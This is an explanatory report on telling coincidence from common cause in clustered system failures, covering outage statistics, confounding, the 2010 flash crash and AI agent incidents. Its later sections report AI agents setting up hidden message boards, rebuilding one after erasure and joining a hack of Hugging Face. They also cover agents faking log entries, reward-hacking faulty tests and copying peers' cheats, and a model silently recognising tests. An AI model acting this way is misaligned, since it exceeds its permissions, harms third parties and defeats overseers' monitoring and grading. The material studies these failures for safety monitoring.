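| 16 November | United Airlines | A system outage, with no further cause reported |
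| 17 November | Apple | An internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | A "technical issue" |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Scheduled maintenance, according to the agency |

The aviation failure stopped takeoffs across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. Many people suspected that the outages were connected. The government and the companies said they had no evidence of a link or that a cyberattack had caused the outages, and Microsoft said its outage was not caused by AI.

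Outages with no common cause cluster more often than most people expect. Suppose that major outages happen independently and average two a week (an illustrative rate, since nobody appears to publish a reliable one). The Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counting independent events, gives a 5.3% chance of five or more in a given week, or about 2.7 such weeks a year.

The answer changes a great deal with the assumed average:

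| Average outages a week | Weeks with five or more | Weeks with seven or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One in 5 years | One in about 230 years |
| 2 | 2.7 a year | One in about 4 years |
| 3 | 9.6 a year | 1.7 a year |

Seven outages would therefore be routine, unusual or almost impossible, depending on a number that nobody had written down beforehand. The definition of "major" matters just as much. Trouble signing in to a hotel chain's website might not have made national news in a quieter month, but after the Microsoft outage and the grounded flights, reporters were looking for more outages. If a team drops Marriott and United from the list, five outages remain.

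People also choose which seven days to count after seeing the outages. The seven outages fell between a Wednesday and the following Tuesday, so counting by calendar week would have split them across two weeks. At an average of two outages a week, there is roughly an even chance that some seven-day stretch in a year will contain seven or more. A team should choose its definition and counting period in advance, then count outages in ordinary weeks to get a base rate.

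A cluster can still be a useful warning. Suppose the team believes that one week in 100 has a common cause strong enough to produce at least five outages. After a week with five or more, the chance of a common cause rises from 1% to about 16%, again assuming an average of two outages a week. Coincidence is still much more likely, but 16% is high enough to justify some phone calls.

### Telling coincidence from common cause

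The best evidence is a record of what each organisation changed just before its system failed. If several had installed the same update or relied on the same supplier, the team would have a possible shared cause to investigate. If their changes had nothing in common, coincidence would become more likely. The public explanations for November are too vague to make this comparison. "Technical issue" could describe almost anything, and Apple's "internal update" might or might not have been a security fix.

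One possible link is indirect. In October, AI had helped people find serious weaknesses in PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world, and the authorities urged everyone to update. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, told Fox News that after this patching some systems did "not come back up" as expected, and that this had happened at the NSA. The agency mentioned only routine maintenance. Both accounts can be true if the agency installed the patches during planned maintenance.

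The ESRB had described this danger five months earlier in *Systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026). It said that if AI finds too many critical weaknesses in a short time, banks may have to choose between leaving them open and installing fixes with less testing, which risks outages. These outages could have a common cause even if no attacker was involved and no AI system had failed. The organisations would need to share only a widely used piece of software and a deadline, not an AI supplier, so a dependence map that covers only AI would miss these outages.

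The evidence for hurried patching is strong in one of the seven November cases. Microsoft's fault seems to have a different origin, because the company started installing the defective fix in the summer, before the PHP alert, though it did not disclose what the fix was for. The published explanations for the other five neither support hurried patching as a cause nor rule it out. "No evidence of a link" is accurate, but partly because the organisations have disclosed so little.

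A regulator could test whether a fix caused outages by comparing organisations that installed it quickly with those that waited. Suppose that 200 organisations installed the fix within a week and 12 of them had an outage in the following days, while 300 waited and 6 of them had one over the same period. The rates are 6% and 2%, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in 50. The comparison could still mislead if the organisations that patched first had older or more complicated systems. Checking each group's outage rate for the month before the alert would help show whether the groups were alike to begin with.

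The team can also test a prediction. On 17 November, US authorities urged organisations to install a fix for Java, another widely used language, after a security company had found a bug with AI's help. If hurried patching causes outages, they should have increased more among Java users than among other organisations in the days that followed. A prediction that holds is much better evidence than an explanation fitted to a cluster afterwards, provided the team wrote the prediction down before looking at the data.

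Clancy (2026) reported in *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* that in early December a speaker or adviser, unnamed in the trade press summary, urged European authorities to find "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by big technology companies. Better-tested fixes from a few large suppliers would reduce the risk for all their customers at once.

A small team can check every cluster if it keeps the first check short. It could call each affected organisation and ask what had changed in the previous three days, which suppliers and software versions the failed system relied on, and whether the supplier had warned other customers. If five outages in a week trigger a check, and each check takes two people two days, false alarms would take about 11 working days a year. Waiting for seven outages would save most of that time, but it would give a common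 cause that had brought down only five organisations longer to reach the rest.

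## When systems affect one another: what observation cannot explain

Systems can fail together because they affect one another, even if they share no supplier, model or update. When Waymo's parked cars set off one another's horns, the company owned all the cars and could change their software. A monitoring team will usually have much less information and control. There are too many combinations of systems to test, different companies hold the records, and even complete records can fit more than one explanation.

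### Too many combinations

At one second per test, all 499,500 pairs among 1,000 systems would take about six days to test, and all 166,167,000 groups of three would take more than five years.

A team can shorten the list by finding out which systems exchange data. If each of the 1,000 systems exchanges data with ten others (an illustrative figure), only 5,000 pairs are in direct contact. But the shorter list would leave out systems that affect each other indirectly, such as two trading programs that exchange no data but respond to the same price and move it when they trade.

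### Records in different hands

Suppose a pharmacy chain's AI agent orders painkillers from a wholesaler whose own agent sets the prices, and one night the price triples. The chain's log contains its orders and the prices it was offered. The wholesaler's log contains the pricing agent's calculations and the orders from every other chain. Each company may find that its agent followed instructions, but neither can explain the price from its own log alone. A regulator might have the power to demand one log but not the other.

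Even with both logs, the team may be unable to tell which event came first. If the agents answer each other within a tenth of a second and the companies' clocks differ by a second, a price rise could seem to come before the order that caused it. Companies could avoid this by synchronising their clocks and giving each exchange a reference number that both sides record. This would take little work if they agreed on it beforehand, but nobody can add the numbers after something has gone wrong.

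### Influence or similarity?

Even if the team gets every log, it may be unable to tell whether one system influenced another. Social scientists face the same problem when they study friends. In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, Shalizi and Thomas (2010) imagine two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Joey's example may have inspired Ian, they may have become friends because they both like thrills, or the bridge may have been collapsing. An observer sees two friends jump in all three cases, but stopping Joey would tend to keep Ian on the bridge only in the first.

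The same thing can happen with AI agents. Suppose a company runs thousands of coding agents in pairs (all figures here are illustrative). Each agent does one task a week and can read its partner's work, but no agent copies another. Half the agents have instructions that stress speed, and they cheat on 40% of their tasks. The others have instructions that stress care, and they cheat on 2%. The company always pairs agents that have the same instructions, but its logs don't record those instructions.

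An analyst compares what each agent did this week with what its partner did last week. If the partner cheated, there is a 95% chance that it was a fast agent, and so its partner is one too. The chance that an agent cheats is then

- 0.95 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.02 ≈ 38% if its partner cheated last week
- 0.38 × 0.40 + 0.62 × 0.02 ≈ 16% if its partner did not

The analyst would probably conclude that cheating spreads from partner to partner, when it doesn't. Knowing that the partner cheated first would not correct this mistake, and a larger sample would only make the estimates of 38% and 16% more precise.

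Shalizi and Thomas prove that, in general, if an unrecorded trait affects both who is connected to whom and how they behave, observation alone cannot separate influence from similarity without strong assumptions. They also show that a popular test for influence can fail. Researchers using the test take one-sided friendships, in which Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey does not name Ian, and check whether Ian's behaviour follows Joey's more than the reverse. In Shalizi and Thomas's simulations, this pattern appeared even when nobody influenced anybody.

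*Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) explains that shared surroundings cause a separate problem, because people who know each other also tend to be exposed to the same things. For AI agents, the shared exposure could be to a faulty test or a server that has gone down.

The best remedy is to record the missing trait. If the logs had included the instructions, the analyst could have compared fast agents only with other fast agents, and would have found that 40% cheated whatever their partners did. Recording such traits is easier with software than with people, because a company can log each agent's model, version, instructions and task. The analyst could also compare each agent with another of the same kind whose work it could not read. If their behaviour was still linked, influence could not explain the link.

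### The crash of 6 May 2010

Financial regulators have far better records than most AI monitors, but much about the US stock-market crash of 6 May 2010 remains in dispute. The Dow Jones index lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and recovered almost all of them in the next fifteen, with no news that day that could explain it. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture briefly sold for one cent, and Apple's for almost $100,000.

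Two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, investigated together. According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, they released preliminary findings on 18 May, their main findings on 30 September (almost five months after the events) and recommendations the following February.

According to the regulators' account quoted in *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts tracking the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price.

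This rule could create a feedback loop. If the market traded 30,000 contracts in a minute, the program would sell 2,700 in the next, about its average rate that afternoon. If the buyers then quickly resold those contracts to one another and doubled the volume to 60,000 (an illustrative figure), the program would sell 5,400, even though nobody new had wanted to buy.

By 2:45, buy orders had fallen to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. The exchange automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and the price then began to recover.

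Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every trade, including the accounts on both sides. They found that high-frequency traders, who buy and sell very quickly by computer, traded in the same pattern during the crash as in the three days before it. An inspector watching one of those firms would probably have seen nothing unusual. The traders who acted as go-betweens never held more than about 6,000 contracts in total, so they could not absorb a sale of 75,000.

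In 2015, US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash with large orders he never meant to carry out. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, went through the orders millisecond by millisecond and concluded that Sarao's were very unlikely to have caused it. His orders were far from the current price, and orders like that had little or no effect on later prices. The large sale in a nervous market fitted the data better.

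Menkveld and Yueshen, in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, suggest that another link may have failed: the trading that normally keeps prices in different markets in line by buying in one and selling in another. They had also obtained the mutual fund company's own trading data, which helped with a narrower dispute. A data firm had argued that the company only waited for buyers to come to it, but the data showed that half its orders were to sell immediately at the best available price.

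Aldrich and colleagues explain that the larger dispute is hard to settle because nobody can rerun the day, outsiders do not have the trading programs' code, and several possible causes were present at once. They also found that reports of trades in a large index fund arrived later and later as prices fell. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to label the reports as late, and prices immediately started to recover. The delay may have frightened traders away, or it may only have been a result of the rush. The exchange's pause came at nearly the same moment, so it is also unclear how much of the recovery the pause caused.

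### 1,200 agents on a message board

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 left records that market investigators never had, including their messages to one another and their written reasoning. OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Two METR staff and the chief scientist of Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying the records, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found.

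OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a set of hacking exercises and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Roughly 30–40% of the targets were impossible to break into in the way the instructions required. Some agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave messages for one another on an internal server. Over about five days, some 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

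The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the exercises were graded. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but believed that a grader would read their logs and reject answers obtained the wrong way. OpenAI used no such grader, so they could have had a perfect score by submitting those answers. The agents passed this mistaken belief on to one another and organised large projects around it.

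The investigators could often follow a message from the agent that wrote it to the agents that read it, and see what those agents did next. This is much stronger evidence of influence than similar behavior alone. Of 30 agents picked at random, nine had taken on work that traced back to a single coordinating agent. Many agents wrote that the attack was unethical or outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group.

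The investigators acknowledge that much remains uncertain. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had faked while testing ways to fool the grader. The fakes the investigators found were small and obvious, but a good fake would be hard to find. Most transcripts were also missing some activity, and none gave the time of each action, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times.

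The three investigators could not read all the material in six days, so they used about $400,000 worth of AI analysis. The analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind roughly 5% of the agents in the attack. The model made mistakes and often accepted the agents' own view of what they were doing. The investigators could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately.

It is also unclear how much of the cheating the message board caused. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. Agents on the board may therefore have been more willing to misbehave from the start, like the fast agents in the earlier example. Wijk and colleagues studied only agents that had used the board. OpenAI could learn more by comparing those agents with others that had the same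 impossible tasks but never found the board.

### What an experiment adds

Researchers can run copies of the same AI agent many times and change one thing at a time, which nobody could do with Ian and Joey. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 such experiments with about 20,000 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked.

Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past a test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time.

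In one experiment, Vaid let agents read a record of their teammates' work and controlled how many accepted cheats it contained. Among agents running the main OpenAI model, 44% cheated when the record contained no cheats and 96% cheated when it contained one. Many of the 44% were probably responding to being told in their instructions that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. For an older OpenAI model, a single cheat in the record raised the rate from 9% to 86%. In a similar test, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

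These results show cause and effect because Vaid decided which agents saw a cheat. The groups ran the same model on the same problems, so the agents that saw a cheat were no more inclined to cheat beforehand than the others.

A company whose agents differ can get the same protection from random assignment. In the example of the paired agents, it could toss a coin for each agent to decide whether it sees a cheat or honest work. Both groups would then have about the same mix of fast and careful agents. If no agent copied what it saw, about 21% of each group would cheat, and the misleading gap between 38% and 16% would disappear. Any gap too large to be due to chance would have to be caused by what the agents saw.

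Vaid planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the latest work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But Vaid did not choose which other agents would cheat, and cheating depended heavily on the problem they were working on. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds if honest agents stayed silent, while none of the 3,055 submissions on the second problem broke the rule. Agents on the first problem therefore had both more cheating neighbours and more temptation to cheat, which explains part of the gap between 44% and 2% if the comparison combines both problems.

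Vaid also ran an experiment in the networks, having the honest agents post warnings in some and stay silent in others. After three rounds, cheating was at 12% in the networks with warnings and 30% in those without.

Warnings were less effective once the record had labeled the cheat as accepted. After the same warning, 82% of agents cheated with that label in the record, compared with 20% without it. Rejecting a cheat also offered only partial protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway. A monitoring team that counts a blocked cheat as a success should also check which other agents saw it.

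The experiments cover only programming problems with a faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. They show that seeing a cheat can make an agent cheat, but not how often this happens in real deployments. Which models copy cheats most may also depend on the setting. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

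### Looking inside the models

An experiment can show that a message changed what an agent did, but not why. Interpretability researchers look for the reason in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it works. Vaid tried this with a small open-weight model, using a detector for signs that the model had been told it could cheat. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (explicit permission), agents averaged 0.49 after seeing a cheat labeled as accepted and 0.35 after seeing the same cheat without a label. The margins of error overlap, so this is only weak evidence that agents treat the label as permission.

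*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method, which trains one model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. The second model can rebuild them well only if the description contains enough information. When Anthropic used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it revealed cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this. The training does not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked these findings in other ways.

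Such tools are becoming more important because models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has shifted from trying to explain models fully to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Monitors based on turning activations into text already run in Anthropic's products, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Smith says in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had made a similar shift a year earlier.

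For now, interpretability can help a provider investigate why one of its agents acted on a message. Regulators and deployers usually cannot do this, because they have no access to the model's activations. If agents from two providers affect each other, each provider can examine only its own agent.

Even fully understanding every agent might not be enough to explain what they do together. The selling program of 2010 followed a rule that fits in one sentence, but nobody could have predicted the crash from that rule without knowing how thousands of other traders would respond.

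### Are such accidents unavoidable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that in some systems, several small failures will sooner or later combine to cause an accident that nobody could have foreseen. The parts of these systems affect one another in ways that nobody planned, which Perrow called complexity. The systems are also tightly coupled, which means that trouble spreads before anyone can step in. Adding safety devices can make such accidents more likely, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest.

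Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, replied by studying organisations that run dangerous systems with few serious accidents. They looked at aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant. In these "high-reliability organisations", people train constantly and report their own mistakes without fear of punishment. They also leave urgent decisions to whoever knows most about the problem, so even a junior sailor on a carrier's deck can stop a landing.

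Both sides have weak points. The Berkeley researchers chose organisations that had done well, and these had money and a strong chain of command. The political scientist Scott Sagan later examined the safety record of US nuclear weapons, which had looked excellent, and found a long list of near misses that fitted Perrow's theory better. But Perrow's theory is hard to disprove, because a supporter can always say that a system with no accidents so far will have one eventually.

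The Hugging Face attack supports the Berkeley side, because there were warnings. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. On 4 July, their heavy traffic on an internal server caused an outage, and OpenAI began a security investigation. Two days later, it switched to a fresh copy of the server, which erased the messages. On 7 July it approved a restart of the experiments, and by the next day agents had built another board. If OpenAI had first found out what the traffic was for, it might have prevented the attack.

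The 2010 crash fits Perrow better. It was over within minutes, and the traders involved belonged to many firms with no common chain of command. Careful habits can make a single AI company safer, but nobody can order a whole industry to adopt them in the middle of a crisis. Loosening the coupling between companies is more realistic, for example with delays that give people time to step in.

### Should regulators stop asking for explanations?

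Jon Danielsson, who directs the Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics, thinks financial authorities should stop insisting on models that banks can explain. In *How authorities should tackle AI challenges*, he argues that banks will use the new AI systems anyway, because any bank that held back would lose business to its rivals. *AI and financial stability* (Danielsson, 2025) adds that a model's explanations of its own decisions are incomplete and often wrong. Publishing how a model works would also help the bank's competitors and attackers.

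Danielsson wants supervisors to test behaviour instead. They would connect their own AI directly to each bank's AI and use it to ask how the bank's AI would respond to, say, a sudden fall in bond prices. Supervisors would also track which models banks use and who supplies them. Because an AI-driven crisis could unfold in minutes, central banks would set up emergency lending that starts automatically when a published condition is met.

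Supervisors may still have good grounds to ask banks for reasons, even though the case against relying on models' own explanations is strong. In the United States, a lender that refuses someone a loan has to give the main reasons, which the applicant needs to correct a mistake. A supervisor could stop requiring explanations of how a trading model works and still require explanations of decisions about individuals.

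Danielsson's own argument also casts doubt on the tests. He warns that because crises are rare, AI has the least data about the events that matter most. A bank's AI may therefore answer unreliably when asked what it would do in a crisis. It might also behave differently if it recognised the question as a test, as Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes did without saying so.

Danielsson also acknowledges that if banks know exactly when automatic lending will start, they may take bigger risks or try to trigger it. He argues that a well-designed rule would keep this temptation small, since banks would have no reason to plan for price falls that the central bank was certain to stop. Such a rule depends on choosing the right condition in advance, and central banks usually prefer to keep their options open.

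The direct links seem worth trying as a supplement. Supervisors would learn more about joint behaviour from them than from each bank's written explanation, provided they combined the answers.

### Acting without an explanation

**Limits and automatic halts.** A limit on outcomes works whatever the cause. Suppose a company has 1,000 purchasing agents that can each spend $5,000 a day but normally spend a total of $500,000 a day (illustrative figures). If they all bought at once, they could spend $5 million without any agent breaking its limit. A daily cap of $1 million on the total would stop them at that point. It would also stop legitimate purchases on an unusually busy day, so someone must be on call to lift it.

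Halts fail if they cover only part of the system. The five-second pause in 2010 applied to a single futures contract. Many shares kept falling after it, and the regulators counted over 20,000 trades that day at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. A halt can also do harm if people depend on the system. Danielsson points out that shutting down a bank's AI could cause more disruption than leaving it on. California's proposed shutdown power would have the same problem. Before asking for a halt, a team should therefore find out what would stop working and test the manual backup.

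In a staged release, a provider gives an update to a few deployments first and waits for problems. This delays the update for the other deployments, which matters most when it fixes a dangerous fault. Staged release is also much better at finding faults in single systems than at finding interactions between systems. If a provider updates a random 1% of 1,000 systems, the trial includes ten systems and 45 pairs, about one in 11,000 of all possible pairs.

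The trial will be more useful if the provider updates systems that interact with one another. Testing a new horn feature in one Waymo car per parking lot would have caused little trouble. If Waymo had tested it in all 50 cars in one lot, the horns would probably have woken the neighbours on the first night, but only in one street. A trial in one place can still miss interactions that appear only at a larger scale.

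**Removing one system.** If a team suspects that a system is causing trouble, it can ask the deployer to switch the system off on randomly chosen days and compare those days with the rest. Random choice matters because a deployer that picked the days itself might choose quiet ones. Users lose the service while the system is off, which could be unacceptable in a hospital. The method also cannot explain an event that happens once in ten years.

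Switching off one system at a time can miss a cause. If either of two systems is enough to cause the problem, nothing will change until the team switches off both. But if many systems stop at once, the team may not be able to tell which ones mattered. On 12 July, many of the agents attacking Hugging Face stopped at the same moment, including the main coordinators, and activity dropped sharply. Nobody can tell whether losing the coordinators alone would have been enough. Agents may also replace what was removed, as they did after OpenAI erased the first message board.

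**Simulations and joint exercises.** Researchers can use simulations to study events that would be too dangerous to cause. Aldrich and colleagues built one in which the risk of a crash depends on the balance between very fast traders and those who trade on what shares are worth. Lee, Cheng and Koh (2011) used nine simulations in *Would Price Limits Have Made Any Difference to the “Flash Crash”* to examine price limits, another possible safeguard. This work needs specialists and computing time, and its results depend on assumptions about how traders behave. A simulation that reproduces a crash shows only one way the crash could have happened.

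In a joint exercise, the companies themselves decide how to respond. The Bank of England ran one in 2024 in which financial firms could change their plans as conditions developed. To see why this matters, suppose that ten banks hold the same bonds. Each bank sells €200 million of them for every percentage point the price falls, and every €1 billion of sales lowers the price by another 0.4 points (illustrative figures).

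If a supervisor asks each bank once about a 5% fall, each answers that it would sell €1 billion. Together they would sell €10 billion, which would lower the price by 4 more points. But the banks would respond to that fall too, and sell enough to lower the price by another 3.2 points, then 2.56, and so on. Each fall is 0.8 times the one before, so the total is

5 / (1 − 0.8) = 25%

Asking only once would have suggested a fall of 9%. The total depends heavily on how much sales lower the price. If €1 billion of sales lowered it by 0.45 points instead of 0.4, each fall would be 0.9 times the one before, and the total would be 50%. At 0.5 points, each fall would be as large as the one before.

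An exercise like this occupies staff at every company for weeks. People may also stay calmer than they would with real money at stake, so a supervisor should not treat the 25% as a forecast. But the exercise could still reveal plans that cannot all work, such as ten banks that each expect the other nine to buy their bonds.
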